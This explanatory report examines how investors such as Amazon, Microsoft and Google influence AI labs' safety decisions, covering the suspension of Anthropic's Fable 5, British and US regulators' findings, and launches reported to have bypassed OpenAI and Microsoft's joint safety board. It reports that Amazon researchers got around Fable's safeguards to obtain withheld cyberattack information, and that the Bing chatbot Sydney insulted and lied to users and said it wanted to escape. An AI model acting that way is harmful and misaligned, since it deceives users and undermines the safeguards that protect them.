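According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower bypasses were possible. It planned to use monitoring to catch people who used them, and required customers' data to be kept for 30 days to help.

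Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable was supposed to withhold. Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials to share its report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning off both models for everyone.

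Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either.

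Both sides knew that some bypass was possible but disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, and the 2023 arrangement left that judgment to Anthropic. A joint board might not have found anything new, but Amazon and Anthropic would have had to settle the disagreement before hundreds of millions of people had the model. They could have compared the bypass with what other models could do, and taken longer than the day or so that officials spent on it. But if Moussouris is right, Amazon might have used its vote to block a model for doing ordinary defensive work.

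Amazon's reason for going to the government is also unclear. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests at their request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Neither Nolan nor Axios reports whether Amazon told Anthropic first. In its 2023 submission, Amazon praised coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw so that the company responsible can fix it quickly. Anthropic has a reporting form and an email address for this purpose, which Amazon could have used without any joint board.

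The episode also complicates the argument that investors will push for early releases. Amazon stood to profit from Fable's success, yet its warning helped take the model off the market. Amazon may have put security ahead of its investment, or it may have had another motive, since it also competes with Anthropic. Its public statement favors neither explanation.

Anthropic fixed the reported problem within three weeks. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), it added a classifier (a program that detects and blocks certain requests) that stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government eased its controls and that Fable was available worldwide again by July 1. The speed of the fix suggests that Anthropic could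 have made it before the launch if persuaded that the bypass mattered, though it doesn't settle whether the bypass was dangerous.

An administration official told Axios in June that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. If the government enforces that, Anthropic will have to start sharing decisions about its most capable models with the government, rather than with an investor.

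## The case that investors have influence without matching responsibility

Amazon has no vote on Anthropic's releases, but it helps determine how much money and computing power Anthropic has and how many customers it can reach. Microsoft has had this kind of influence over OpenAI since 2019. Critics of these partnerships think investors with such influence should have some responsibility for safety, and that they now have very little.

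### How the argument runs

The argument starts with the lab's dependence on its investor. A lab needs a lot of money and chips to train a frontier model, and a company that supplies both can set conditions, such as a revenue target or a promise to sell through the investor's cloud. These conditions can affect how quickly the lab works and which options it keeps open, even if they don't mention safety.

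The investor also profits when the lab releases a model. In January 2023, a memo to Microsoft's directors projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. (The 2025 reorganization replaced that arrangement with shares.) But if a release goes badly, the investor can truthfully say that the lab trained and approved the model.

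Suppose an investor will pay its next $5 billion only if the lab reaches a revenue target by the end of June. The lab cuts its planned safety tests from six weeks to two so that it can launch its model in time. The model then helps someone attack a hospital's network. The investor never asked for shorter tests and may not have known about them. The lab's managers made the decision, but they would have decided differently without the target. Critics would say both companies contributed to the attack, though the public will probably blame only the lab.

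An investor could reply that every company has deadlines, and that people don't usually blame a bank when a borrower cuts corners. This is a fair defense for an ordinary shareholder, but a weaker one for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which, unlike a typical lender, also rent computing power to the labs and sell the labs' models.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own part in the outcome, rather than blame only the official at the top or the organization as a whole.

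*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on earlier work about computers to apply the problem to machine learning. The most visible cause of an accident is often far removed from the important decision. In the hospital example, the visible cause is the model's answer to an attacker, but the important decision may have come months earlier in a funding negotiation.

Each company also sees only part of the supply chain, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. For example, Anthropic knows that Amazon sells Claude but may know little about what Amazon's customers do with it. Often no single company can fairly answer for the result. Yet most proposed rules assume that some company has the power to control the system, as the paper's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss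 new work, points out.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not consider questions about harm theirs to answer. Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that modularity makes large systems possible but also scatters the knowledge needed to foresee harm, so people find it harder to feel responsible. The study covered engineers rather than investors, so it supports the critics only by analogy. An executive at a cloud company could think of Claude as a finished part in the same way, but the interviews don't show that any executive does.

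*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among companies that share a system by looking at what each one contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. This supports the critics, because an investor can bear some responsibility without controlling the lab. It also limits their claim, because an investor that supplied only money, knew nothing about the tests and could not have stopped the release would bear very little.

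Applying these criteria requires facts about how the companies deal with each other, but researchers have collected relatively few such facts, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google are partial exceptions because regulators and a court have obtained some of their contracts and internal messages.

### Critics of self-regulation and of Amazon

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. They later argued in *The Economist* that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

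Toner and McCauley were criticizing self-regulation by AI companies, so their argument counts most directly against leaving safety to the lab. It does not show that an investor should share the job, because Microsoft has profit incentives too, and a joint board of two companies that both want to launch might not be much better. Their reasoning better supports a regulator that earns nothing from the launch.

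Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the US nonprofit AI Now Institute, criticized Amazon's first investment in Anthropic when it was announced, saying Anthropic would struggle to avoid Amazon's influence. The companies had presented the deal as a way to expand access to safe AI, but in her view it showed that "productization has taken over". Her comments, which the institute posted on its website, were a prediction about the partnership rather than a finding about how it had worked.

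These critics favor different remedies. Vipra's worry suggests that Amazon should have less influence over Anthropic, while the research on supply chains suggests that a company with influence should carry more responsibility. Giving Amazon a vote on Claude releases might add responsibility, but it would also increase the influence that worries Vipra. Amazon could take on some duties without gaining power over Anthropic, such as passing on evidence of misuse or testing the models it sells on its own cloud.

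### The reported veto of 2019

OpenAI's charter promises that if another lab comes close to building AGI safely before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing and help that lab. The aim was to avoid a race in which each lab skipped precautions for fear of losing.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led safety work at OpenAI when Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019. His main safety demand in the negotiations was a promise about a possible merger, according to Tech Brew, a newsletter that summarized a New Yorker investigation based partly on his notes. As the deal closed, Amodei found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

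If Amodei's notes are right, OpenAI left the promise in its charter but could no longer merge with a safer rival unless Microsoft agreed. Anyone who relied on the charter would have misunderstood what OpenAI was free to do. This would be a clear case of an investor's contract weakening a lab's safety commitment.

The evidence comes from one side of an old dispute. Amodei now competes with OpenAI, although he wrote the notes while still working there. Tech Brew reports no instance of Microsoft using the veto. Microsoft and OpenAI also replaced their 2019 contracts in 2021 and again in 2023, so the veto may not have lasted.

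Microsoft could argue that any investor would want this protection. A company that has just put $1 billion into a lab doesn't want the lab to hand its staff and research to a competitor. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes Microsoft's veto rights under the 2023 contracts as mostly typical protections for financial investors. A veto over mergers would usually be one of these, so Microsoft may have asked for it without thinking about safety at all. But this is close to the critics' complaint, since a routine financial term could cancel an unusual safety promise.

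### Microsoft and Altman's return

The directors who dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, had several complaints, including some about safety reviews. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. By the next day its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company for people who might leave OpenAI, and on November 19 Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed that it would take anyone who wanted to come. On November 21 OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the directors would leave.

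Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, but its job offer to OpenAI's employees changed the choice facing the board. Employees are more likely to carry out a threat to resign if they can keep working together elsewhere. Toner testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat much more credible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman and then to bring him back. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

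Nadella acknowledged at the same trial that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. Musk's lawyers contrasted his choices with the departing directors, who had expertise in AI safety and governance. "I proposed mostly general business leaders," Nadella answered, as quoted by Luciano-Adams. "I didn't think the challenge was safety." He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep the company from collapsing. He also said the old board had never given him a straight explanation, and that a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies.

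The CMA had already studied these events using the companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman, and OpenAI's own executives and staff organized the petition to bring him back. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. It also found that Microsoft gave its views on the new board only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was not decisive.

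Nadella's testimony makes Microsoft's part in choosing the directors look larger than this, but it doesn't contradict the CMA, because a company can reject candidates without being able to appoint its own. Bret Taylor, who joined the board that week, testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments.

The episode is better evidence of influence over safety than the reported veto because Nadella described his role under oath. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman if it thought he was handling safety badly. Microsoft treated the problem as one of management, helped reverse his dismissal, and had a say in who replaced the directors. It took on no duty to check how well the new board supervised safety.

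Microsoft can fairly say that the alternative might have been worse. If most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued their work at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Microsoft's influence in November 2023 also did not permanently determine who would oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI later enlarged its board, and by January 2025 it had ten directors, most of them independent, including Zico Kolter, who came to chair its safety committee.

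### Contract terms that affect a launch

Investors can also influence a lab through ordinary contract terms. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes contracts and internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The report omits many names to protect business secrets, so it is often unclear which companies a finding concerns.

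At least one partnership required the lab to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good and as current as those on its own service. The lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. Under Microsoft's 2026 contract with OpenAI, new OpenAI products normally go on sale first on Azure.

A contract that forbids a lab from releasing a model on its own service before the investor's is mostly about sales, but it can affect safety. A cautious lab might want to release a model only on its own service for a few weeks, where it can see how people use it and withdraw it quickly. Under such a contract, it has to launch on both services at once or wait. Waiting isn't necessarily bad, because the investor could use the time for its own tests, but the lab loses one careful way of releasing a model.

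Investors also had several ways to learn about a lab's plans. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. In its coverage of the trial over OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialized its technology. The FTC's staff found that investors could see how labs developed, tested and deployed their models.

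An investor with this access can't easily claim ignorance of how the lab works, but it could know how the lab runs its tests without knowing that the lab has just failed one. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would keep receiving information, and that regular meetings with stakeholders would strengthen collaboration on safety and security. The FTC report doesn't detail what these meetings covered, so they are weak evidence that Microsoft knew about particular dangers or took responsibility for them.

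The contracts also required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investors' own cloud services. One cloud company wrote that this limited its possible losses, because it could resell any equipment it built for the lab or use it internally. Another company had said publicly that its cloud deal was separate from its investment and that different teams had handled the two. The staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw their cloud deals and investments as linked.

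Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken a risk when nobody else would, and that its rewards reflected this. The cloud company with limited losses may not have been Microsoft, and an investor can still lose what it paid for its stake. But his defense concerns financial risk, while the critics ask who is responsible for the risk to everyone else. Microsoft does not reduce that risk by investing more of its own money.

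The FTC's staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and their views were not necessarily those of the commission. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that such partnerships can lock labs in. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Melissa Holyoak, a fellow Republican commissioner, joined, supported publishing the report but called its section on possible effects speculation, based on a quick study of only three partnerships. The warning about lock-in is in that section, but the contract terms, including the restriction on launches, are in another. Critics can therefore cite that restriction even if Ferguson is right about the section on possible effects.

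### Three British decisions

The CMA reviewed all three original pairs under merger law. It considered whether the investor had "material influence" over the lab, meaning the ability to affect the lab's policy. This is the lowest of three levels of control that the law recognizes, and the next is the ability to determine policy.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Finding on the investor's influence |
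|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not control |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No conclusion |

Microsoft admitted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, telling the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research, safety work and products. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its account and described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs, whose names the CMA blacked out. OpenAI had a reason to emphasize that power, because it was planning its reorganization at the time and complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use the process to gain influence.

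The CMA examined internal documents as well as OpenAI's own account, and concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's influence had limits, because OpenAI had made a deal with Apple, raised money from other investors and won the right to get some computing power elsewhere.

OpenAI says it decides its own safety spending, which makes it harder to blame Microsoft for shortfalls. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. The team got only 1 or 2 percent, according to Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker. If OpenAI made that choice alone, critics should blame OpenAI. A shortage of computing power may have made the promise harder to keep, but Tech Brew doesn't connect the shortfall to Microsoft.

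By contrast, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google held only non-voting shares, but had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The two companies were often in contact, mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google. Anthropic welcomed the decision and called itself "an independent company", according to the East Anglian Daily Times.

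Amazon had similar rights to consult and advise, and consistently denied having material influence. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says that such rights could contribute to influence but leaves open whether Amazon had it, so the decision doesn't show whether Vipra was right. The CMA had no power to go further because Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant market. Amazon welcomed the outcome and said that its investment encouraged competition, as Computing's *CMA clears Amazon's £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* reports.

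Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove saw the CMA's decision not to act on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a sign that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* also quotes Microsoft, which said that the partnership promoted competition and innovation. The CMA did largely agree with the critics that Microsoft influenced OpenAI.

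All three decisions predate large changes in the partnerships. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, so Microsoft probably has less influence over it than in March 2025. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $230 billion with Google and Amazon. The CMA thought Anthropic had avoided depending on a single supplier. Anthropic still has several suppliers, but commitments of this size would make it much harder to leave either investor.

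### What a competition test leaves open

The CMA was looking for influence over a lab's "policy", meaning its behavior in the marketplace, including its strategy and its ability to pursue commercial goals. Such influence is not necessarily connected to safety. Microsoft might talk OpenAI out of working with a competitor without affecting any safety tests. Google might have no influence over Anthropic's strategy but still be the first company able to see that a Google cloud customer was misusing Claude.

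Merger law also has rules that make sense for competition but not for safety. The Amazon inquiry ended because of the size of Anthropic's British sales, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The CMA could no longer act on the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019 because too much time had passed. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. An investor could therefore have a great deal of influence over a lab without the CMA finding a merger.

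It is more useful to judge an investor's responsibility by what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented at each stage, even if a court might divide legal liability differently. These decisions do not prove that safety is entirely the lab's job, but nor is an investor responsible for everything a lab does just because it has influence there.

Amazon, for example, had little responsibility for flaws in the training of Fable 5, because Anthropic trained the model. But once Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, Amazon knew about the problem and could act on it, at least on Bedrock. It would have had some responsibility for what it did next even if it had owned no shares in Anthropic.

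Amazon warned the government, and Microsoft tests its own products. These actions count against the charge that investors take no responsibility, but they mostly concern the investors' own clouds and products. They don't address the pressure an investor puts on a lab through funding targets, computing power or a say in choosing directors. A lab may already have shortened its tests by the time the investor has a product to check.

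### Four factual questions

Supporters of joint review, supporters of leaving safety to the lab, and critics of the investors disagree partly about values, such as how much a company owes the public for risks it helped create. They also assume different things about what the companies do.

The critics' case is weaker if Microsoft and OpenAI both waited for approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board even when the delay hurt them, because Microsoft then accepted a real duty along with its influence. The case is stronger if either company could launch without approval, since the board was then closer to an adviser.

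When an investor puts a lab's model into its own product, the lab can reasonably take the lead on safety if its rules apply wherever the model is used. But if the investor can replace those rules with weaker ones, safety can't be left entirely to the lab.

An investor that hosts a model on its cloud and keeps the records of how people use it to itself has taken control of part of the job of monitoring that use, whether or not it does the monitoring.

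The companies may also count the same work twice. If an investor's safety report mostly repeats the lab's results, the investor has done less to match its influence than a reader of the report would think.

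## Launches reported to have bypassed the joint board

According to press reports and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the two companies did not always wait for their joint Deployment Safety Board. The reports concern four episodes between late 2022 and late 2023, which journalists and lawyers have sometimes mixed up. Microsoft's test in India is the only one for which there is good evidence that a model reached users without the required approval.

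| Episode | Date | Model | What the joint board had approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | Late 2022 | An early GPT-4, by most accounts | Reportedly nothing |
| New features | Late 2022 | GPT-4 | Reportedly one feature out of three |
| Launch of Bing Chat | February 2023 | GPT-4, before its official release | Unknown |
| Dispute over a new version | Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | The model, according to OpenAI's technology chief |

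These accounts also involve OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint board. Three of its members, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, supported dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023.

### The Bing test in India

By November 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing with users in India, about three months before it announced Bing Chat. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the test as public and gives the chatbot's code name as Sidney, which most reports spell Sydney. Futurism later reported that in late November some testers complained on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum that the chatbot was hostile. The complaints got little attention until February 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed them out. By then, users elsewhere were seeing the same behavior, and Fortune (2023) noted that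 people in India had apparently seen it months earlier.

Microsoft first said that the tests had used older technology. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The company told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature it had been testing for more than a year. Both statements could be true even if Microsoft also tested a new model in India in 2022.

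Later reports say that Microsoft did bypass the joint board. Windows Central, summarizing a press report about Altman's dismissal, says that Microsoft released a test of GPT-4 in India before the model's launch. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also covered the test in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes their finding that Microsoft had not completed a required safety review. The quoted passage calls the software an early version of ChatGPT, while Mowshowitz's commentary calls it an early version of GPT-4.

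Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4. If that is correct, the tests could not have bypassed the joint board, because by OpenAI's account no model before GPT-4 was eligible for the board's review.

Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam Online. The site places the reversal after the New Yorker investigation, but its report is muddled on other points, so Microsoft may have corrected its account earlier. The reversal is plausible because Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next model with it in the summer of 2022, in time for a test that November.

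Even so, GPT-4 may not have caused every complaint that November, since Microsoft could have been running older and newer models side by side. The complaints would have been useful to a safety review either way, because they came from ordinary people using a chatbot much like the one Microsoft was about to launch.

Reports conflict over what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online says that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that OpenAI's leaders did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and nobody told the executives that Microsoft had gone ahead.

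McCauley learned of the test by chance, when an OpenAI employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored". The employee's question suggests that people inside OpenAI were talking about the test, but it does not prove that Altman knew. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in the earlier press report.

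If nobody senior at OpenAI knew, Microsoft could go around the joint board without its partner noticing. If Altman knew and kept quiet, OpenAI passed up a chance to object, and the directors couldn't act because they didn't know. Either would be a serious weakness in a joint review, but only the first would be mainly Microsoft's fault.

The test may have done little harm. Given what outside testers found about early versions of GPT-4, the most likely danger of using the model in a search engine was that it would insult or mislead people. But a company can't know how dangerous a model is until someone has checked. If Microsoft could skip the review for a fairly harmless model without consequences, it would have less reason to wait for the review of a more capable one.

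Mowshowitz also thinks the India test had a lasting effect, by putting Sydney into the text that later models learned from. That effect is hard to attribute to the test, because far more people wrote about Sydney after the public launch in February, and they probably would have done so without the earlier test.

### Altman's account of new GPT-4 features

Around the time of the India test, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved three features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites a series of posts in which Farrow dates the conversation to late 2022. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The panel was probably the joint board, given what OpenAI has said about the joint board's review of GPT-4.

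A feature added to an approved model can need its own approval because it can make the model dangerous in a new way. Suppose a board has approved a model that answers questions, and the company then wants to let it send emails. A false answer might mislead one person, but a model that sends emails could mislead thousands before anyone notices.

An executive could therefore honestly say "it's approved" while thinking only of the model, not the features the company planned to add. This is the most charitable reading of what Altman reportedly said. It is less plausible if the unapproved features were the most controversial ones, because people usually remember which decisions caused an argument.

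The allegation concerns what Altman told the directors, not whether OpenAI released the two features without approval. OpenAI may have obtained approval before releasing them, and the panel may have been doing its job well by holding back the features that worried people most. But the directors relied on Altman to tell them what the panel had decided, and they learned that its decisions differed from his account only because Toner asked to see the paperwork.

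### Bing Chat and OpenAI's warnings

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. A photograph in Mollman (2023) shows Altman at Microsoft on February 7 to discuss integrating the chatbot into Bing.

That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's team had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot too early, when the GPT-4 model it was based on was still unreleased. According to The Verge's summary, which the site techyes reposted, OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly to avoid inaccurate and unpredictable answers, and warned that reducing them might take time. Microsoft released the chatbot despite these warnings.

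Within days, Bing Chat's replies to users included insults, lies and sulking, as well as claims that it could identify its enemies. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. Fortune reported that both companies hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft cut conversations to five turns, and restoring long exchanges took months of work.

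OpenAI reportedly warned of roughly the problems that followed. But advising a company to move slowly is different from forbidding a launch, and the report does not show that Microsoft released Bing Chat without the joint board's approval.

If the board did have the power to approve Microsoft's launches, OpenAI might not have needed to rely on advice, because its members on the board could have argued for a delay and perhaps forced one, depending on the voting rules. The board may have approved the launch despite objections from some OpenAI staff. Or perhaps OpenAI's team warned informally because it did not expect the board to stop Microsoft. Altman's appearance that February makes it less likely that OpenAI's leaders tried hard to block the launch.

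Microsoft could reply that it did move slowly. It opened the new Bing to a limited group of users first, and told Semafor that it was still testing the chatbot and collecting feedback. Some faults are hard to find without outside users, because a company's testers can't anticipate everything that thousands of people will type over hours of conversation.

Although a limited release is a sensible way to find such faults, Microsoft had already let people in India use a similar chatbot, and some of them had reported hostile behavior. Microsoft said that what it learned there informed its work on the new Bing. Either the complaints did not reach the people deciding on the launch, or those people thought they could manage the problem. In a joint review that included the complaints, Microsoft would at least have had to explain which it was.

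### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, an updated and cheaper version of GPT-4. The launch raised the question of whether a new version of a reviewed model needs its own review.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct account in a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

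Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, according to a Verge report reposted by techyes (2026). Kwon's account did not match Altman's. Murati then made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory's short summary of her testimony.

Sutskever had raised the same matter in a 52-page memo sent to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the Deployment Safety Board. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, shows that he had little direct knowledge of this. All the screenshots in the section came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, he said he didn't know.

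Eddy also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but later realized his knowledge was only secondhand. He said he had not since learned anything that contradicted Murati, and that his lesson was that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, replied that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

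Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. Murati is the better source because she said she had made sure the review happened. Both versions could be partly right if the board reviewed the model only after its release, but this is a guess. A dated approval from the board would show whether and when the review happened.

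McCauley gave another version of the story in her deposition, according to a Business Insider report that appears in Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She testified that Altman had wrongly said the legal department saw no need to review GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. This seems to merge two episodes. The India test took place a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, the model involved in the disagreement about the lawyers' advice. Either McCauley or the reporter may have made the mistake. Someone who read only this report would think that OpenAI, rather than Microsoft, had tried to avoid a review in India.

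Murati, who spoke to both Altman and Kwon, didn't think Altman had told her the truth, though there might be an innocent explanation for what he said. The capability thresholds are not public, and people might interpret them differently for an improved version of an approved model. Kwon might have told Altman that the rules were unclear, and Altman might have taken this as permission.

The dispute also shows how a launch could bypass the joint board without anyone defying it, since whoever decides that a model falls below the threshold can keep the board from considering it. If OpenAI's executives could make that decision themselves, relying on one colleague's account of what the lawyers thought, the board's authority depended on someone like Murati checking that account.

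### How far the accounts support each other

Press reports in early 2023 dealt mainly with the chatbot's behavior and relied on users' public posts and statements from Microsoft. Reports on what the companies told each other came later and relied much more on insiders.

The New Yorker investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair, though he thought it sometimes made events look more suspicious than they were. He also found its account of Altman's dismissal consistent with his own earlier reporting. That gives the account some support, but the same few people may have spoken to several reporters.

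Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all testified about the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever got his information from Murati, and McCauley received Sutskever's memo. Unless McCauley also heard about it from someone else, all their testimony rests on Murati's firsthand account.

Most of the witnesses had some reason to be biased. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after trying to remove Altman, and Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But Murati criticized Musk too, recalling him "creating chaos" among top executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

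Sutskever had a reason to protect OpenAI. He still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible, though it doesn't give him firsthand knowledge of the board.

Toner's testimony was more about the quality of the reviews. She compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a settled way of testing whether they are safe. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes her as saying that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If Toner is right, a model could have gone through the board in the early days without a very careful review.

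Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company had become more focused on products and had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. She had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Campbell's fear is interesting because Microsoft was supposed to provide the second check on OpenAI. But it is a judgment about Microsoft's culture, which she gave as her understanding at the time. An OpenAI lawyer asked a witness, evidently Campbell, whether she knew how she had ended up in the courtroom. The lawyer withdrew the question after an objection, but Lopatto also questioned why the witness was there, since she had been neither a director nor an executive.

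Microsoft's lawyers tried to distance their client from the events in the case. Lopatto writes that whenever they questioned a witness, they asked whether Microsoft had been there for the events described. Pointing to Microsoft's absence was reasonable in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it would be a poor defense of the joint board, since Microsoft was supposed to take part in the board's reviews.

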